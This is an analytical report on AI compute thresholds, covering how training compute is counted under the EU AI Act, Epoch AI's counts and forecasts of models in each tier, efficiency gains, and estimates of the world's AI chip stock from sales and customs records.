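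The guidelines also give "training compute" two meanings. For a model that poses no systemic risk, the term covers only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. To assess whether a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP, a developer must use the broader cumulative total. The model in the example therefore has a training compute of about 9 in the narrow sense and 11 in the broad one. A table that used whichever figure applied to each model would switch counting rules at the boundary between two tiers.

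Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (July 2026), a law firm's update, still describes the 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models as current. That threshold uses the narrow meaning.

### Why a plain sum can mislead

Even a complete count of operations can be a poor guide to what a model can do. In a joint 2025 article, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind argued that an unweighted sum treats every operation as equally useful, although some kinds of training improve a model far more than others. They estimate that pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, so the sum then mostly measured pre-training.

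The main example compares two OpenAI models. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 50% on the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics test. o1-high, which had extra training in reasoning, scored 77% and 95%. A table could therefore list nearly the same total compute for two models that differ greatly in mathematics.

Unlike the test scores, the compute figures are guesses. Epoch AI acknowledges that OpenAI has not published how much compute o1-high needed, and that the model may not have been based on GPT-4o. The estimate that the reasoning training used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training is therefore uncertain. So is the claim that the same amount of extra pre-training would have made almost no difference. o1-high also spends longer on each answer, so some of its advantage comes from inference rather than training.

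DeepSeek's R1-Zero gives similar evidence. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which took about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training. The scores compare earlier and later versions of the same model, so the developer's starting point is known.

Giving each kind of training a weight would be difficult because the usefulness of an operation varies greatly even within post-training. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of post-training for Tülu 405B, an open model from the research institute AllenAI, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the model's original training compute. They cite an improvement in average test score from 58.2 to 61.2 for that stage. A weight based on o1-high would be useless for it, and the value of each technique also depends on the model it starts from.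 Epoch AI and its co-writers propose no weights, and they think too little is known about how these methods interact to create a reliable metric.

They also give examples of compute that a sum of pre-training and post-training leaves out. Microsoft's phi-4 was trained partly on text that GPT-4o generated. They put the compute for that text at about 25% of phi-4's pre-training budget, and call phi-4 a relatively extreme case. This figure must also be an estimate, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size. For distillation, they cite DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute.

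Epoch AI's own estimates for individual models also exclude synthetic data generation, so its total for a model like phi-4 would omit all the compute used for that step. The estimates are unweighted sums of pre-training and post-training compute.

### Narrow or broad counting

The case for narrow counting is mostly practical. A developer can work out the figure before training begins, and two companies that train similar models will get similar figures. A broad count raises harder questions, such as how to divide a year of basic research among the five models that benefited from it. Casper and colleagues accept that some grey areas are inevitable and would allow estimates, for instance when a developer has bought answers from another company and can't know how much compute was used to produce them.

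One argument for broad counting is that exempting an activity gives developers a reason to shift work into it. A company could put most of its compute into a teacher model that it never releases, then sell a student model distilled from it that falls in a lower tier. Even developers who aren't trying to avoid a threshold have a reason to use distillation, because it makes models cheaper to run. A narrow count would then place some very capable models in the same tier as ordinary ones.

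Broad counting can count the same compute more than once when an analyst adds models together. If the teacher in the example is also a product, its training compute appears in its own entry and again in the student's. A developer that distilled five students from it would appear to have used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train the teacher, when it had used 2 × 10^25. The broad figure is better for assigning the student to a tier, but a total across all models should include the teacher's training only once. Itemised reports, which Casper and colleagues recommend, would let an analyst calculate both.

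## Model databases and forecasts: how many models fall in each tier

Researchers count the models in each tier by collecting compute estimates for individual models in a database. Epoch AI maintains the most comprehensive public one, with over 3,700 models, and most published counts and forecasts draw on it. These counts and forecasts mainly concern two boundaries: 10^25 FLOP, from the EU's AI Act, and 10^26 FLOP, which some US government rules have used.

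### The count above 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. The newest entries, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Veo 3, date from spring 2025. The list had not changed as of November 2026, and there seems to be no newer public count of similar quality. Epoch AI believes another 22 models fall below that threshold but can't confidently rule them out.

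Epoch AI looked for candidates by reviewing releases from companies with enough hardware to train a model above the threshold. It also searched leaderboards and popular downloads for models that performed as well as ones already known to exceed it. It counts a model and its fine-tuned variants as one. It labels nine of the 33 estimates high-precision, 14 low-precision and ten speculative. Eight of the speculative entries, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no compute figure, and Epoch AI included them because of how well they perform and how much hardware their developers have.

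When a developer publishes too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI often estimates a model's compute from its test scores. It fits a curve relating scores to compute for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to find the compute that matches the new model's scores. Epoch AI tested the method on models with known compute that it had left out of the fit, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size can easily put a model in the wrong tier. Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method gives 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold. Nine of the 25 models with a compute figure are above that threshold by less than a factor of two.

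One of the nine models, Inflection-2.5, is included because of an assumption. Its developer reported using 40% of the compute of GPT-4, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI entered 10^25 FLOP instead, because Inflection-2.5 outperforms its predecessor, which used 10^25 FLOP.

Coverage is worse in lower compute tiers. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) counted 127 models known to exceed 10^23 FLOP and 94 more that probably did, up from two in 2017. By May 2025 the known total was at least 324, but only 156 of those met Epoch AI's criteria for a "notable" model, which include being highly cited, widely used, expensive to train or the best at some task. Forecasters generally use only the notable models, so they miss about half of the known models in this tier.

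### Kumar and Manning's forecast

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives the most detailed forecast of these counts. It uses 296 notable models released from 2017 to 2023, excluding 2024 models because many had not yet been added to the database.

They begin with all the computing done for AI and assume it grows about 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of the 6.3-fold annual growth in training compute in the database and a 3.4-fold rate from another forecast, which gets three times the weight. They admit the weighting is subjective. They assign 40% of the computing in 2025 and 2026 to training released models, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to inference, experiments and other work.

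Kumar and Manning next divide the training compute among models of different sizes. The largest model of 2023 was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Models within a factor of ten of it used about 90% of that year's training compute in the database. Models ten to a hundred times smaller than Gemini Ultra used about 9%, and nearly all of the remaining 1% went to models a hundred to a thousand times smaller. Kumar and Manning found a similar pattern in earlier years. They assume that it continues and that the largest model of each year uses between 5% and 50% of the total. Their program draws models at random from each size band until it has used up the band's compute, and repeats the simulation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

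Given the 90% figure, a total for the compute used to train notable models in 2023 would mostly have measured the top band, so growth in that band would have shown up clearly. Totals that include inference and experiments may be much less concentrated.

Kumar and Manning expect 103–306 models to exceed 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, by the end of 2028, and 45–148 to exceed 10^26 (both 90% intervals). The table gives their median forecasts, with the intervals in brackets.

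| Year | All models above 10^25 by year's end | All models above 10^26 by year's end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

Kumar and Manning checked their method by running it for 2020 to 2023, and the intervals contained every observed count. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because they fitted the model to data from those same years. The forecast for 2025 is a better test. By spring, Epoch AI's list had 33 models, which was above the lower bound of that year's interval, but the list stops too early to show whether the median was right.

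Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and the length of runs, then estimates how other models are distributed below it from the historical pattern. It forecasts about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. Kumar and Manning's median for the same date is 24, but the agreement is only weak evidence for either forecast because both extrapolate from the same database. Erben and colleagues also used Epoch AI's data to project the number of models above 10^25 FLOP for three dates up to August 2026. Across these dates, their intervals range from 25 to 2,007 models.

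None of these forecasts gives the number of models a law would cover. Kumar and Manning point out that EU and US rules don't apply to a model offered only in China, but might apply to a company that modifies someone else's model.

### Fixed and frontier-relative thresholds

The number of models above a fixed compute threshold rises by more each year. Kumar and Manning's medians imply about 22 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and 48 in 2028. A frontier-relative threshold moves up with the largest training run to date. If it is set at one-tenth of that run's compute, their median stays at 14–16 new models a year.

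Much of the steadiness in the count of models close to the largest comes from the method, though a regulator with a fixed number of staff might well prefer that count. Kumar and Manning assume that compute is spread below the largest model in roughly the same way every year, so the count can hardly change. Their historical counts vary more, with 7 such models in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. Epoch AI's median scenario has 11 models a year near the frontier by 2030, and its aggressive scenario has 56.

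A frontier-relative tier can also use rank instead of distance. In Epoch AI's database, a model is "frontier" if it ranked near the top by training compute when it came out. In April 2025 Epoch AI defined this as the top five, but its *Data on AI Models* (2025) now uses the top ten. An analyst who compared counts of frontier models under the two definitions would find growth that came partly from the change.

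### The missing figures for 2026

Applying a frontier-relative threshold requires knowing the size of the largest training run. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It also reported that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. One more year at that rate would put the largest run at about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

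The more likely explanation is that developers stopped publishing enough information for outsiders to tell whether their runs were growing, though they may have stopped making them larger. Leading closed models of 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 4, appear to have no public compute estimates. Test scores are little help, because Epoch AI does not use them to estimate training compute for reasoning models, whose scores also reflect the compute used for each answer.

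The gap affects both types of threshold. Nobody outside the companies can say how many 2026 models exceed 10^26 FLOP, so Kumar and Manning's interval of 12–38 for the end of the year can't be tested properly. A boundary set at a tenth of the largest known run would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, but it should be 2.5 × 10^26 if the trend has held. The lower boundary would cover many models the rule was meant to leave out. Developers could also influence the boundary by choosing what to disclose, which Erben and colleagues list as a drawback of such thresholds.

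### How quickly a capability moves down the tiers

Even with perfect counts, "above 10^25 FLOP" would describe different abilities in different years, because training methods keep getting more efficient. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates of this gain from 3× to 60× a year. The high end comes from Aaron Scher's 2025 estimate of roughly 16× to 60×. Among the lower estimates, a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others found a 22,000-fold gain over a decade, or about 2.7× a year.

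*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on a single capability scale. Its estimate of how fast efficiency has improved is higher than those of earlier studies but broadly consistent with them. A rate of 6× a year is a reasonable middle case for a calculation.

Suppose a capability needs 10^25 FLOP of training today. At an efficiency gain of r a year, it needs 10^25 / r^t after t years:

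| Annual gain | After one year | After two years | Time until it needs 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 16× | 6.3 × 10^23 | 3.9 × 10^22 | 10 months |
| 60× | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^21 | 7 months |

The compute needed for a given capability falls below a frontier-relative boundary even faster than below a fixed one, because the boundary rises while the compute needed falls. If the largest run grows fivefold a year and efficiency improves threefold, a capability that needs exactly the boundary amount this year will need only a fifteenth of next year's boundary. If efficiency improves sixfold, it will need a thirtieth. A stable count of 15 models a year is therefore weak evidence of how many developers can build models as capable as last year's 15.

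Whether a fixed threshold should be raised or lowered also depends on which estimate of efficiency gains is right. Erben and colleagues want the EU to raise its threshold, partly because they think training runs are growing faster than efficiency is improving. Training compute is growing four- to fivefold a year, so they are right if efficiency improves 3× a year but not if it improves 6×. They name two developments that could undermine their approach. If efficiency improves rapidly, regulators might have to lower the threshold, which would bring in many old models along with the new ones. Developers might also stop training larger base models and instead improve existing ones cheaply through post-training.

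A steady annual rate is a simplification. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gain depends heavily on how much compute is used. At the scale of leading models in 2023, it estimates a total gain of about 3,360-fold over the same decade, or 2.3× a year. For tiny models of 10^16 FLOP, the gain may have been only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give for hardware. The gains also came in a few large steps. The switch from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer used in modern language models accounts for 72% of the improvement on a logarithmic scale. Another step of that size could quickly move a capability down two tiers, but several years might also pass with much smaller changes.

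### Access and performance effects

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown describe two consequences of better compute efficiency. The access effect is that more organisations can afford to train a model with a given level of performance. The performance effect is that each organisation can get better performance from the compute it already has.

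Suppose a university can afford 10^24 FLOP, a company can afford 10^27, and efficiency triples every year. The university can't build a model that needs 10^25 FLOP today, but it will be able to in a little over two years. After two years, the company will be able to do with 10^27 FLOP what would take 9 × 10^27 today. So the company will have gained new capabilities by the time the university reaches the old one, and it will still have a thousand times as much compute. If efficiency gains are larger at larger scales, the company will pull further ahead.

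In practice the company's budget would probably grow too. Erben and colleagues report that the industry has tended to put its efficiency savings into larger models instead of spending less. The organisations with the most compute are therefore likely to reach new capabilities first, and counting the models in the top tier helps a government know where to look for those capabilities. The count helps much less with a capability that is already dangerous and getting cheaper to develop. *The Closing Window* warns that developers could eventually train such models on small clusters that nobody monitors, and control through compute would then probably stop working.

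### GPT-5 and the order of models within a generation

Higher tiers don't always contain better models, even among models released within months of each other. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 was probably the first GPT model to take less training compute than its immediate predecessor. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 scores 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. The best models improve by about 0.55 a year on that scale, so OpenAI gained about a year's progress while apparently using less compute for the final training run.

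Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI focused on post-training. Newer methods for training models to reason made post-training compute far more useful, and Epoch AI estimates that they could cut the pre-training needed for the same performance by a factor of roughly ten. In its example, a developer spending $2 million on post-training could cut its pre-training spending from $200 million to $20 million and get a similar result. Applying the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments, data and time than OpenAI had, with rivals such as Anthropic already ahead in coding.

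"Training compute" here means compute used in the final run only. OpenAI's total spending on research compute, which covers experiments as well as final runs, grew from an estimated $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall than developing GPT-4.5. A table of models would show training compute falling from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 while the company's total use of compute was rising quickly. Epoch AI expected the fall to be temporary because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon be a large part of the total.

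Nobody outside OpenAI knows the actual figures, and Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4.5 are hard to reconcile. Its list of models above 10^25 FLOP gives 6.4 × 10^25. Its article on GPT-5 uses an illustrative cost of around $200 million for GPT-4.5, but says in a note that the true cost was probably only slightly below the $500 million for Grok 4. If a dollar bought as much compute for GPT-4.5 as for Grok 4, GPT-4.5 took between 2 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is a tier higher than the list's figure.

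Other models' scores also don't follow the order of their training compute. Grok 4, the largest known run, scores 2.51 on the scale, below GPT-5. OpenAI's o4-mini scores 2.47, well ahead of Claude Opus 4 at 2.26. Epoch AI thinks o4-mini took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, because it is small, and estimates 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4. The comparison is imperfect because the tests gave the two models different settings for how long to reason, and both compute figures are speculative. Still, a threshold at 10^25 FLOP would probably have excluded o4-mini, the stronger of the two.

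### Thresholds as a first filter

The Canadian AI developer Cohere objected to compute thresholds early on, in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), which argues that compute does not determine capability and capability does not determine risk. Better data, fine-tuning and new designs can improve a model without more training compute. Risk also depends on what is in the training data, where people use the model and how much safety work the developer has done. Sara Hooker, who led Cohere's research lab, made this case at greater length in an essay the same year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and that fixed thresholds are likely to fail.

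Cohere's examples of small models beating large ones are weaker evidence than they look, because they compare parameters rather than compute. Meta's Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, an older model, with about a twentieth as many parameters. But Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, against 3.5 trillion for Falcon. By the formula 6 × P × D, Llama-3 8B took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP and Falcon took 3.8 × 10^24, about five times as much. Cohere also wrote that no existing model was likely to meet the thresholds. That was probably true of 10^26 FLOP in July 2024, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 had passed 10^25 the year before. The later case of o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 supports Cohere's argument better than its own examples do.

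Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for. They would use compute only as an initial filter. A model above the threshold would trigger a notification and capability tests, and the test results would determine which safeguards it needs. On this view, it isn't a serious problem if some models above the threshold are harmless, because the tests will show that. Capability tests are a better guide to risk than compute, but they come too late to serve as the initial filter.

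*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) reaches a similar position, though it is more sceptical. It advises against using training compute alone and notes that compute doesn't measure how widely people use a model, but concludes that compute thresholds, if used at all, may work best as an easy first screen.

Erben and colleagues, who are outside experts, advise the EU to use the filter to select the 10–20 most advanced models, since regulators can evaluate only a limited number. They suggest raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the European Commission had not committed to any update by April 2026. By Kumar and Manning's median estimates, a threshold of 10^26 would cover 7 models at the end of 2025, 24 at the end of 2026 and 47 at the end of 2027.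 It would therefore match the advice for only about a year before needing to rise again, unless the EU also released older models from their duties.

The filter argument works well for false positives but much less well for false negatives. A dangerous model below the threshold triggers no notification or mandatory tests, so a regulator may never learn that the filter missed it. Some developers may stay below the threshold on purpose. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists ways to get frontier capabilities from a model under a threshold, including reusing parts of existing models and using more compute on each answer, and finds that no current threshold regime imposes a duty tied to inference.

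*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines the frontier by a 12-month window instead of a compute line, though it acknowledges that time-based thresholds also have problems. Erben and colleagues point out that the AI Act provides a partial remedy by letting the EU's AI Office classify a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold. To do that, the office needs information about models whose developers had no compute-based duty to notify it.

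## Estimates of the world's compute from chip sales and customs records

Few developers of leading models publish enough for outsiders to place their models in a tier, but most companies that sell AI chips publish their revenue. Epoch AI uses that revenue to estimate the number of chips sold, and then the world's total computing power. This total is not broken down by tier, but it sets an upper limit for the top tier.

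### From revenue to chips

Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the computing power in Epoch AI's data. It reports quarterly revenue for its data-centre computing products, which came to $102.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025. Epoch AI treats 95–99% of this as hardware sales, splits it among chip models using remarks from earnings calls, and then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price to estimate how many chips were sold.

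For the third quarter of 2025, Epoch AI put sales of the B300, then Nvidia's newest chip, at about $23.3 billion. At an average price of $43,000, the calculation is:

$23.3 billion / $43,000 ≈ 541,000 chips

541,000 chips × 2.53 ≈ 1.37 million H100-equivalents

The price is hard to estimate because large buyers get discounts and Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers. Epoch AI's 90% range for this chip in this quarter is 461,000 to 638,000.

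Shipment figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide a check on the method. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 6 million of the newer Blackwell generation, not counting China. He was counting the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell chip separately, so the 6 million is equivalent to 3 million chips. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. The Blackwell estimate is about 15% too low, which is decent for a method that relies on press reports of prices.

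Estimating the number of Google's TPUs takes more guesswork. Google buys them from Broadcom, which doesn't publish the price, so Epoch AI estimates what a chip costs to make and adds a profit margin. A chip that costs $1,000 to make would sell for $2,000 at a 50% margin and about $2,860 at 65%. Epoch AI considers that range plausible, so the choice of margin alone can change the estimated number of chips by more than 40%.

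Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output by combining the estimates of outside analysts, who disagree. Its figure for 2025 is about 800,000 chips, while the US Commerce Department's was 200,000, possibly because the department counted only chips made entirely in China. Epoch AI's 90% range for that year is 450,000 to 620,000 H100-equivalents. The department's 200,000 chips would come to only about 150,000 H100-equivalents even if all of them were Huawei's faster model. The range therefore reflects disagreement among the sources Epoch AI trusts, but not the chance that those sources are wrong.

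Estimates can be far off, as Epoch AI's count of Amazon's chips was. In January 2026 Epoch AI had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips in its data, with a note that it was relatively confident of more than 2 million. In February Amazon said that 1.4 million had "landed", and Epoch AI adopted that figure. The correction removed about 0.7 million H100-equivalents, roughly 4% of the world total. It would matter much more in a table of compute by company, because most of these chips probably serve Anthropic.

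Epoch AI says most of its ranges span about a factor of two from bottom to top. Some errors will cancel in the world total, but a mistake about Nvidia's prices would affect most of it.

### From 15 million to 20 million

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates the release to 8 January 2026. Epoch AI's later documentation gives about 20 million sold through the end of 2025, including over 10 million in 2025.

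The later total is a third higher than the one from months before, but most of the difference has causes other than growth in the stock over that time. The entries in a late-January version of the data add up to about 18 million, even though Nvidia's figures stop in October 2025 and AMD's last quarter is missing. The later total covers all of 2025, and it also reflects a lower figure for Amazon's chips and the addition of Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer whose sales come to only about 35,000 H100-equivalents.

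Newer figures cover single vendors. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a page listing its recent results, reports that Broadcom shipped TPUs worth 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter. If sales across all vendors in 2026 are 2.5 times the 10 million H100-equivalents sold in 2025, in line with the recent trend, the total would reach about 45 million by the end of 2026. This is a rough extrapolation, and Epoch AI's own total could be quite different.

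Counting chips gives a very different picture of growth from measuring their computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 1.07 million AI chips in the third quarter of 2024 and 1.03 million a year later, a fall of 3%. Over the same period, the estimated computing power of the chips sold each quarter rose from 0.83 million to 2.37 million H100-equivalents, because Blackwell chips had replaced most of the Hoppers and nearly all of the slow H20s made for China.

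### Sold chips and running chips

Epoch AI counts chips on delivery, so its total includes some that still lack racks, cooling or an electricity connection. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, which covers individual developers, allows for a lag between when Nvidia books a sale and when the customer can use the chips.

The lag between a chip's sale and its use has a large effect because so much of the stock is new. If every chip took one quarter to come online, the chips running at the end of 2025 would be those sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI's quarterly data after the Amazon correction. With a lag of two quarters, the figure would be about 12 million. So the 20 million sold might mean 12 to 16 million in use, though both lags are assumptions.

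The general rule is simple. If the stock of sold chips grows by a factor of g each year and the lag is L years, then:

running stock = sold stock × g^(−L)

When the stock triples in a year, as it did in 2025, 76% of it is running if the lag is three months, and 58% if the lag is six months. If growth slowed to a doubling each year, 84% would be running with a three-month lag.

The lag between chips being sold and running distorts the growth rate only if it changes. If the sold stock tripled in a year while the lag lengthened from one quarter to two, perhaps because new sites were waiting for power, the running stock would grow only 2.3-fold. Once the power arrived, running capacity could jump even in a year of ordinary chip sales.

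### Seven months or nine

In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that AI computing capacity had doubled every seven months since 2022. In October it reported that new capacity was doubling every nine months. Both results describe the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, but over different periods.

For the January figure, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithm of quarterly sales from 2022 onwards. That gives growth of 3.3 times a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The October figure of 2.5 times a year starts in 2024, so it leaves out the 2023 surge that followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

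Epoch AI presented the January result as growth in total capacity, although the fit used sales. The distinction matters because sales growth has been far from steady. If it were steady, total capacity would soon grow at the same rate as sales. A June 2026 entry on Epoch AI's *AI data centers* also gives a seven-month doubling time, but for the record capacity of a single data centre.

Forecasts depend heavily on the assumed growth rate. Sales in the third quarter of 2025 were 3.9 million H100-equivalents. If sales grew 3.3 times a year, they would reach 42 million a quarter after two years, compared with 24 million if they grew 2.5 times a year.

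The list of vendors also affects the trend, because Epoch AI's data begin in early 2022 for Nvidia, late 2022 for Google, and 2024 for AMD, Amazon and Huawei. The table gives totals in millions of H100-equivalents, summed from the entries in the January 2026 version, before the Amazon correction.

| Third quarter of | All vendors in the data | Growth in a year | Nvidia alone | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
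| 2022 | 0.07 | – | 0.07 | – |
| 2023 | 0.39 | 5.3× | 0.34 | 4.6× |
| 2024 | 1.36 | 3.5× | 0.83 | 2.4× |
| 2025 | 3.89 | 2.9× | 2.37 | 2.9× |

With all vendors included, growth slows every year. Nvidia's growth slows sharply in 2024 and then picks up. Most of the difference between the two growth rates in 2024 comes from the three vendors that enter the data that year. Epoch AI says that these vendors made up less than 10% of chip production in early 2024 and that their absence before then probably has little effect on the trend. But in its own table, they account for about 25% of the computing power sold that quarter, or roughly 20% after the Amazon correction. The nine-month figure largely avoids this problem because all five vendors are in the data from the start of its period.

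There may have been a further slowdown since 2024, but Epoch AI finds that it isn't statistically significant. It could also be a lull between chip generations, as Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

### Memory and the Inference Performance Index

For most chips, converting to H100-equivalents gives about the same answer in 16-bit as in 8-bit, because their speed roughly halves when the number of bits doubles. Cambricon's main chip, the Siyuan 590, is an exception. It counts as 0.26 of an H100 by its reported 8-bit speed and 0.35 by its reported 16-bit speed, though there is little public evidence for either speed.

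Peak speed is a worse guide to inference, where a chip often spends most of its time reading from memory. Suppose a chip performs 2 × 10^15 operations per second, reads 4 trillion bytes per second, and runs a model with 100 billion parameters, each stored in one byte. Each token requires about 2 × 10^11 operations, which take 0.1 milliseconds, and a read of all 100 billion bytes, which takes 25 milliseconds. Doubling the chip's memory speed would nearly halve the time per token, while doubling its arithmetic speed would make almost no difference.

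Companies reduce this problem by serving many users at once, so the chip reads the parameters once for all of them. In the example, the arithmetic would take as long as the reading once 250 replies were in progress. Sharing is less effective for AI agents, which work through a task in many steps and build up a long record of what they have read and done. The chip stores intermediate results for each agent's record in memory and has to reread them separately for each agent as it produces new tokens. *InferenceX Research*, from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, describes agents' work as long sessions that reuse nearly all the earlier text, and argues that this changes what a hardware benchmark has to measure.

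In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index, which compares chips on memory and the links between chips as well as on operations per second. Combining the index with the sales data gave the estimate that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. By that ratio, each H100-equivalent of capacity could on average do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

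H100-equivalents don't measure that kind of improvement. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80, but each counts as one H100-equivalent. The B300 has about 100 gigabytes more than the B200, but Epoch AI counts each as 2.53 H100-equivalents. When Nvidia's customers moved from the B200 to the B300 during 2025, the extra memory added nothing to the world total. Changes like this probably explain part of the gap between 4.6 and 2.6.

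The index is the better measure for a government worried about how many agents could run at once, while operations per second are more useful for working out the largest possible training run.

### Retired and missing chips

Epoch AI doesn't subtract chips that owners have switched off from its total. The error is small for now, because chips last roughly three to six years and those sold in 2022 account for only about 0.28 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents, or 1.4%. Without the chips sold in 2022 and 2023, the total would be about 8% lower.

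Ignoring retired chips when adding up sales causes only a small error while sales grow quickly, but the error becomes large if growth slows. If chips last four years and sales grow 2.5-fold each year, the chips retired in any year amount to about a fortieth of the chips sold that year. If sales stopped growing, retirements would match sales within four years. The number of chips in use would then stay constant, but the sales total would keep rising.

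Missing vendors are a larger gap. Epoch AI thinks the chip designers it leaves out probably account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. They include Microsoft and Meta, which has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own mostly low-powered chips. Intel is also left out, but it fell short of a $500 million sales target in 2024 and later wrote off $361 million in AI chip inventory. Epoch AI reasons partly that a company as large as AMD in this market would have attracted more attention, which is sensible but hard to test. Ten per cent of the 2025 total would be 2 million H100-equivalents, more than all the chips in the data up to the end of 2023. Epoch AI also leaves out consumer graphics cards, some of which people use for small AI jobs.

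### National shares from customs records

Sales figures seldom show where a chip ends up. Epoch AI's import data, published in October 2026, combine customs records with estimates of domestic production. They indicate that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself.

Epoch AI's sales data allow a rough check on the Chinese share. The Nvidia models made for China come to about 0.38 million H100-equivalents through 2025, Huawei's chips to 0.71 million and Cambricon's to 0.04 million. Together they are a little under 6% of the 20 million. This figure and the 10% from customs records may both be right, because the customs estimate extends into 2026 and China also has ordinary Nvidia chips that arrived before the US restricted exports or that smugglers brought in afterwards. But with estimates of 6% and 10%, the share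 is not known precisely enough to show a small change from one year to the next.

Customs records are especially unreliable when chips are smuggled. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. It regards the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. An analyst who used only Malaysia's records would have counted most of those servers as still in Malaysia.

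Customs records for chips also miss those that enter a country inside other products. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, reports that the United States declared only about $40 billion of chip imports in 2023. Those imports and domestic production together would account for just half of the chips the country consumed. Much of the rest presumably came inside phones, servers and other finished products. UN trade data also treat Hong Kong and mainland China as separate customs areas, so a chip that passes through Hong Kong can be counted as an export twice.

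A chip's location doesn't show who uses it. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* covers hardware that people physically moved into China. It leaves out chips abroad that Chinese companies rent through the cloud, a practice US rules generally allow. A Chinese developer could therefore train a large model on rented chips abroad without adding to China's share.

Computing power is also hard to compare between countries. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, but only by rated speed, which may not match performance in real use. The Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI's data on computing clusters and treated the Chinese figures as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and China discloses little. It left China out of its chart of planned clusters.

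A country's share of the world's compute also doesn't show how its chips are divided among clusters. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The size of China's biggest clusters is more informative than its share of the world total for judging whether it could carry out the largest training runs.

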